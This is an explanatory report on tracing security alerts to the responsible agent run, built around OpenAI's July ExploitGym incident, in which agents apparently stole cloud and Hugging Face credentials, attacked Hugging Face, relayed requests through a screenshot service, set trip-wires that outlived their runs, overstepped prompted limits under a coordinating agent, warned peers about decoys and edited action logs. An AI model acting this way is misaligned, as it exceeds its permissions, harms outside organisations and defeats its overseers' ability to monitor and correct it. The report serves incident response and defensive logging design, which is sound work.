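In 2020, the security company FireEye discovered a major espionage campaign after an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told two committees of the US House of Representatives that the alert came in late November. It had an obvious innocent explanation, since people often register new phones when popular models come out. Mandia called it a "severity-zero alert", according to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. Staff still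 asked the employee, who had not registered a new phone.

More than 100 employees worked on the investigation that followed. They found that the intruders had accessed tools FireEye used to test its customers' security. The company disclosed the attack on 8 December, when it still didn't know how the intruders had got in.

After exhausting almost every other lead, the investigators examined a server that ran Orion, business software from SolarWinds. They took the software apart and found malicious code hidden in its updates. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways to detect the code the next day. Mandia testified that the code had led to breaches at dozens of organisations and left thousands more vulnerable.

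The alert passes the counterfactual test for the misuse of the employee's account but not for the malicious code, because it would not have fired if the intruders had used the code without registering a phone. They had already been in FireEye's network for "several months", according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*. The link between trigger and harm was still closer than on 19 July, because registering the phone was a step in the same intrusion.

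According to The Record, US Senator Mark Warner argued that the campaign would still have been undetected if FireEye had not disclosed it. This is plausible, since Mandia said that victims had not known about their breaches until someone else told them. But the investigators deserve at least as much credit, because they kept going when they could have stopped after finding the stolen tools and closing the intruders' access.

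FireEye could also check the innocent explanation by asking one person. A team that receives a similar alert about an agent needs a record of which credentials someone has approved for that agent. Without that record, nobody can quickly disprove that the agent probably needed a new credential.

### Planted tests and decoy credentials

A security team can run the counterfactual test by staging a harmless imitation of one harmful act. For example, an employee could use an agent's role to read a fake billing password and send a fake customer file to an outside server. The employee would avoid the scans, failed logins and heavy traffic that might accompany a real attack. The team would record whether an alert fired, how long it took, and how responders who did not know about the test explained the alert.

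To measure how often the detector catches the harm itself, the team must leave the side acts out of the test. Suppose the detector has a 10% chance of catching the theft of the file and, as calculated earlier, a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 side acts. If these chances are independent, a replay of the whole attack would set off an alert 68% of the time. The team might conclude that it detects most data theft, although a thief who avoided the side acts would escape 90% of the time.

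OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. It is also investing in continuous tests of its isolation barriers against simulated attacks. OpenAI gives no results, so the tests' effect on coverage is unknown.

The number and variety of tests also matter. If a detector catches 30 out of 30 planted acts, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 90%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it misses 10 out of 10, the true rate could be as high as 26%. These figures assume independent tests, but running one script 30 times mostly tests the same path and can miss a blind spot elsewhere.

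Decoy credentials, such as fake passwords planted to trigger an alert when used, pass the counterfactual test by design, because using the decoy is the act the team wants to detect. Employees can use a decoy to check that the alert reaches the right person. If agents encounter the decoy during their work, the team can also measure how often they try to use it. For example, if transcripts show that 40 runs opened a file containing the decoy and six of them tried to use it, the observed misuse rate among those runs is 15%.

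If no agent uses the decoy, the agents may have behaved well or never found it. A decoy can't show how many agents used real credentials, or what they did on another company's servers. OpenAI could have planted false passwords throughout its research environment without learning anything about the real ones its agents stole from Hugging Face.

Planted tests are also limited to harms that someone has already thought of, so a high score on them is poor evidence about new harms. Before May, few security teams would have tested whether agents could use a software store as a message board, and fewer still would have tried putting the messages in folder names.

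Agents may also recognise a decoy and warn others. METR found that agents on the July message board sometimes warned newcomers not to look at answers others had generated by cheating, because they believed the scorer would disqualify any agent whose transcript contained one. If agents treated a suspicious password the same way, one warning could make the decoy useless against the whole group while they kept sharing real credentials.

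## Tracing an alert to the agent and the action

An alert about privilege use typically identifies a role, but hundreds of agent runs may be using that role at once. Investigators then must work out which run made the call, which command produced it and whose task the agent was doing. OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned roles associated with its research Artifactory, and staff linked it to ExploitGym only later.

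### What a shared credential hides

OpenAI gave many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential so that their agents could fetch software. If log entries identify only that credential, an investigator can't tell which agent made a request, whether a thousand requests came from one agent or many, or whether the agent that left a note also read the reply. The caller might not be an agent at all, since anyone who stole the credential would produce the same entries.

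The number of agents that could have triggered an alert can be very large. According to METR, the ExploitGym experiments that OpenAI started on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, of which only about 1,200 used the message board.

OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks that its controls were meant to address. After the outage of 4 July, it removed the shared credential from new workloads, but this didn't give each agent its own identity. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. He writes that agents built their second message board through a part of Artifactory that required no login. On 9 July, agents also obtained anonymous access tokens. Anonymous requests are even harder to trace than those made with a shared credential,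 unless the log also includes something like a network address. OpenAI has not published what Artifactory's logs contained.

How far investigators need to trace a call depends on what they want to do. On 19 July, responders stopped all the active ExploitGym runs, so they only needed to know which evaluation was responsible. To stop one run and spare the others, they would have needed to identify the run. Poor attribution makes containment more disruptive because staff have to stop everything that might be responsible. To prevent a repeat, investigators also need to know what command the agent issued and why, which can take much longer to find out.

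### From the call to the person responsible

Seven links connect a logged call to a person. Each has its own record, and investigators can lose any of them:

| Link | Where to find it | How investigators lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | `userIdentity` in the service log | The agent uses a machine's role or a stolen credential |
| Session | Session name, creation time and temporary key ID | The launcher gives every session the same name, or several runs share one session |
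| Workload | Container ID and network address in the scheduler's records | Containers share an address, or an outside service relays the request |
| Agent run | Run ID in the launcher's records | A script keeps working after the agent stops |
| Tool call | Command and time in the transcript | The transcript has no times, or one command starts many later calls |
| Instruction | The prompt and any messages the agent received | Another agent sends the instruction through an unrecorded channel |
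| Responsible person | The launcher's record of who started the run | A schedule or a shared service account starts it |

OpenAI's agents broke several of these links in July, mostly as a side effect of trying to reach something else. According to Willison's account of the talk, they obtained cloud credentials from the instance metadata service, which gives a machine's temporary credentials to programs running on it. Logs record calls made with these credentials under the machine's role. If agents had done this by noon on 19 July, that would explain why the alert concerned Artifactory's roles, but OpenAI has not said so.

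Agents also hid the origin of some requests by using a public screenshot service as a relay. An agent gave the service a long web address that contained a complete page, including code. The service's browser ran the code, which requested data from other sites and displayed the responses, and the agent read them in the screenshot. The requests to those sites would have come from the screenshot service's network address. Tracing them further would require the service's records, which it may not have kept.

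A call can come from a run that has already ended. METR found that agents set up automatic "trip-wires" that sent information to the message board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped. An investigator who checked only the runs active when the message was sent would miss the run that set up the trip-wire.

The instruction behind a call may also come from another agent. METR examined 30 randomly chosen runs and found that nine had received assignments from a single coordinating agent, either directly or through other agents. In its prompts, OpenAI had told these agents to use only one specified vulnerability. An investigator would need to read the prompt to see that an agent had overstepped, and the message from the other agent to see who had asked it to. Without the prompt, the investigator might wrongly conclude that the agent was doing its assigned work.

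### Identities that persist when roles change

The simplest improvement is to give each agent its own identity, as Microsoft Entra allows. This distinguishes a refund agent from a translation agent, but a hundred copies of the refund agent may still share one identity, so the log also needs a run identifier.

AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* describes several labels that a launcher can attach to a session for this purpose. One is the session name, and an administrator can require principals to use a particular name when they assume the role. Others are session tags, such as `task=refunds`, which appear in the record of the request that opened the session. Administrators can also use these tags in access policies to control what the session may do.

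Session names are a poor way to trace an agent that moves from one role to another, because each move opens a new session that can have a new name. Alibaba Cloud, whose access system has a similar feature, warns that changed session names make it hard to identify the original operator. The source identity, which both companies offer, avoids this problem because it stays the same across those sessions.

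Suppose Ana Silva starts the refund agent. The launcher takes on the role `report-writer` with the session name `run-4471` and the source identity `ana.silva+run-4471`. The agent then uses that role to take on `billing-reader` and names the new session `test`. The log entry for a later password request shows `billing-reader` and `test`, neither of which identifies the run, but it also shows the source identity, `ana.silva+run-4471`. If the agent tries to set a different source identity when it changes roles, AWS refuses the request.

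The source identity is only as reliable as whoever sets it, because AWS doesn't control the value. The customer has to make sure the launcher sets it before the agent receives any credentials. An administrator can write the role's trust policy so that nobody can assume the role without an accepted value. The field holds at most 64 characters, which is enough for a person and a run ID but not the task, so the launcher must record which task each run ID refers to. CloudTrail omits the source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of a company's employee or another user who signed in through an outside identity system.

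Credential theft can also defeat the source identity. If one agent posts its temporary credentials to a message board and a second agent uses them, every resulting log entry carries the first agent's run ID, which correctly identifies the session but not the caller.

Agents from outside companies need another label. When a supplier uses temporary access that a customer has delegated to it, CloudTrail records the supplier's AWS account in a field named `invokedByDelegate`, according to AWS's *CloudTrail*. The customer can then distinguish the supplier's actions from those of its own staff. The field doesn't identify the agent, so the customer has to ask the supplier which one acted.

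### Delegation tokens and trace identifiers

An agent often acts for a particular user. If it uses that user's credential, the log attributes the agent's calls to the user. A delegation token avoids this by naming both parties in one signed credential. For example, a token for a user named Ana might contain `sub: ana.silva` for her and `act: refund-agent` for the agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force defined the `act` field in a 2020 standard. If the refund agent passes work to a translation agent, a new token can list both agents, with the translation agent as the current actor.

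The token shows that Ana delegated some authority to the agent, but not that she wanted this call. The service also has to log both Ana's name and the agent's. If it checks the token but records only `ana.silva`, the investigator can't tell from that log entry whether Ana or the agent made the call, just as if the agent had borrowed her credential.

A trace identifier links individual actions rather than parties. The software that runs the agent's tools creates a random value for each tool call, saves it in the transcript and sends it with every request the tool makes. Each service copies the value into its log. An investigator can then search for the value to find every request from that tool call, even if the services' clocks disagree.

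Cloud services may not record a customer's own identifiers, but they often supply usable ones. CloudTrail, for instance, records an ID for each request, and AWS normally returns that ID to the caller with its response. If the tool saves the ID in the transcript, the investigator can match the CloudTrail record to the transcript entry exactly.

Trace identifiers work best when the agent uses tools that its developers wrote. An agent with a command shell can send a request without the identifier or copy one from another run. A gateway outside the sandbox can help, since it can keep its own record of which container opened each connection. It would not have helped with requests that agents sent from servers they had taken over elsewhere, such as the sandbox hosted on Modal.

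### One alert and three candidate runs

Suppose the refund company's launcher has given every session the name `test` and hasn't set a source identity. An alert flags a request for the billing database's password. The log entry shows that a session of `report-writer` made the request at 10:14:37 from the address 192.0.2.44. AWS had issued the session's temporary credentials at 10:12:05.

The launcher started 60 runs that day. Only three were active at 10:14:37:

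| Run | Active | Address | Credentials issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4470 | 09:58:10 to 10:21:30 | 192.0.2.44 | 09:58:12 |
| 4471 | 10:12:03 to 10:19:48 | 192.0.2.44 | 10:12:05 |
| 4472 | 10:13:20 to 10:26:02 | 192.0.2.51 | 10:13:22 |

The time of the call narrows the 60 candidates to three. The address excludes run 4472, which reached the internet through a different gateway. Runs 4470 and 4471 share an address, but only run 4471 received its credentials at 10:12:05.

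The investigator then opens the transcript of run 4471 and looks for the command. If the transcript shows a request for the password at about 10:14:37, the call, the run and the command are consistent. If it doesn't, another agent or an outsider may have used the session's credentials, or the transcript may be incomplete. Matching the session alone would not reveal either problem, so this check is worth making even when only one candidate is left.

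Matching by time also assumes the caller was still running. If a script from an earlier run could have made the request, the investigator should start with the session's creation time and use the list of active runs only as supporting evidence.

### Clock error and batched records

Matching by time becomes risky when the session details are missing. Suppose the alert shows only the role, the address and the time of the call, which leaves runs 4470 and 4471. Both agents requested the password. The owner of run 4470 had approved its request, but nobody had approved the one from run 4471. The clock on run 4471's machine is five seconds fast:

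| Run | Actual time of request | Time in transcript | Gap from the alert's 10:14:37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4470 (approved) | 10:14:34 | 10:14:34 | 3 seconds |
| 4471 (not approved) | 10:14:37 | 10:14:42 | 5 seconds |

An investigator who picks the nearest time chooses run 4470 and closes the alert as approved work. The investigator can avoid this mistake by measuring the clock error with an event that appears in both records. AWS logged the start of run 4471's session at 10:12:05, but the machine recorded it at 10:12:10. Subtracting five seconds from the transcript's times puts the password request at 10:14:37, the time of the alert.

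Matching all the calls together also helps. The service log contains two password requests, at 10:14:34 and 10:14:37. The earlier one matches run 4470 exactly, so the later one is left for run 4471.

Batching is harder to correct because the error varies. Suppose the machine saves its commands every 30 seconds and labels each command in the batch with the time of the save. The unapproved request would then appear at 10:15:00, 23 seconds late, while another command in the same batch might be only two seconds late, so no single correction would work for both. The software should record when each command began as well as when it saved the entry.

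The number of possible matches grows with the uncertainty. If 100 runs each make the same kind of call once every ten minutes on average, the role makes one such call every six seconds. The expected number of unrelated calls close enough to be mistaken for the right one is:

expected matches = calls per second × width of the time window

If the times are accurate to within two seconds either way, the window is four seconds wide and contains 0.67 unrelated calls on average. If the error is up to 30 seconds either way, the window is a minute wide and contains ten on average. For a 97% chance that the window contains no unrelated calls, the times must be accurate to within about a tenth of a second either way, assuming the calls are independent.

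METR's transcripts contained approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct them, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls. The estimates were good enough to chart how the attack developed over several days, but they would be poor evidence for picking out one agent among hundreds active in the same minute.

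The text of the messages was much more useful for matching. METR searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each of 100 messages randomly sampled from the board. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Text alone can identify the author of a long message with unusual wording, but not the agent behind a routine file request.

The agents' names for themselves were less reliable. METR at first thought that "PHASEONE" on the message board meant a stage of a project, and learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that it referred to an agent. Two agents with the same task had also used it in their names. An investigator can search for such names, but the launcher should assign each agent's identity, since it can make that identity unique.

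### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence

Neither company could have traced the whole July attack from its own records. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system that appeared to be built on security-research software, but it did not know which language model the system used. The disclosure contained no account name, address or hostname that another company could have looked for in its logs. Publishing such details can warn an intruder, but withholding them makes it harder for a company to recognise that an attack came from its own systems.

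OpenAI found the connection by investigating the alert of 19 July. It learned that an earlier ExploitGym run had stored a file on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Analysis of the file led to a single account on that platform, in which agents had kept stolen credentials and attack tools. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account.

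OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. According to Willison, this was how OpenAI realised that its agents were behind the breach. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same Organization 1 account.

Each item could have had another explanation:

| Evidence | Alternative explanation | Strength |
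|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials | A different intruder had used credentials that were exposed publicly | Moderate |
| OpenAI's Artifactory hostname appeared in Hugging Face's investigation | Someone outside OpenAI had taken control of Artifactory | Strong evidence of the server, weak evidence of who was using it |
| Both investigations found the same Organization 1 account | Two intruders had found the account's leaked password | Moderate alone, strong with the files stored there |

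The credentials are the hardest item to grade. OpenAI writes that they were the ones Hugging Face had found an attacker taking, so they weren't replaced purely as a precaution. But it doesn't say whether they came from the public dataset where an agent had found 14 user credentials, or from inside Hugging Face's servers. Anyone could have copied the public ones, so a match on credentials from inside the servers would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI is suitably cautious, saying the match made it "possible" that the incidents were the same.

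The hostname is better evidence because an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use an internal OpenAI server. The hostname probably appeared because agents sent some outside requests through Artifactory. Together, the hostname and the shared account make it very unlikely that these were two unrelated attacks.

A human intruder who had broken into OpenAI's Artifactory could also explain all three items, because that person could have used the hostname, stored files in the outside account and stolen the credentials. The matches show that the attack passed through OpenAI's infrastructure, but investigators needed the agents' transcripts to establish that OpenAI's agents carried it out.

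METR reviewed about 1,300 of those transcripts and could attribute specific steps to individual agents. Agent 38148c found and shared the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and the next day devised the dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose its settings. Another agent, JAN183411, was the first to run its own commands on the servers. OpenAI selected and supplied the transcripts, so METR's review was not fully independent, but it gave much more direct evidence than the three matches.

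A victim can see little of this, as Hugging Face's later reconstruction shows. The company had the logs from the agents' sandbox, but its summary, which Schneier on Security quotes, refers throughout to "the agent" in the singular. METR found that about 700 agents took part. Agents that share tools and relays can easily look like one attacker from outside.

### Comparing service logs, host records and transcripts

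Investigators can trace a call with more confidence if they compare records from several places:

| Record | Best evidence of | Main gap | Who might alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service log | Which credential made a call, and whether it succeeded | The agent's task and reason | Anyone with administrator access to the log |
| Host records | Which program on a machine ran a command or opened a connection | Activity on other machines, and anything lost when a container shuts down | Anyone with root access to the machine |
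| Agent transcript | The command, the instruction and the agent's stated reason | Scripts that continue after the run | Anyone who controls the software that runs or records tool calls |

A service's log is usually the best evidence of whether it handed over a password. The transcript is better evidence of why the agent wanted it, though the agent's stated reason may be incomplete. Host records connect the two by showing which program sent the request. They are the easiest to lose, because an organisation may delete a container within minutes of a run ending. Saving the container's process and network records before deleting it would preserve that connection.

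METR found that some of the July transcripts were incomplete or inaccurate, so investigators should not rely on transcripts alone. Redwood Research reports that agents changed some of the action logs within their reach, even though they knew these logs were not the source of the transcripts. In the transcripts it reviewed, Redwood did not see them successfully change the source. The agents were clearly willing to edit that record, so it was protected by its location.

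The copy of the message board was less secure because OpenAI collected it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the copy in any important way, but cannot rule it out. A copy made continuously on a separate system would have removed most of that doubt.

Organisations should therefore keep their records outside the agent's reach. Services and machines can send each entry immediately to a separate account where the agent's roles have no permission to change or delete anything. The launcher should write the run ID. The logging system's credentials should not be kept in a store that the agent's machine can read. OpenAI's sensor credentials were in such a store on 19 July.

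Separate storage protects entries only after they arrive. An agent with root access can stop a machine from sending its records, or send false ones. Investigators can look for this by checking each service's log against the transcripts. If a service logged a password request but no transcript contains a matching command, the cause may be a leftover script, a stolen credential or an altered transcript, all of which warrant investigation.
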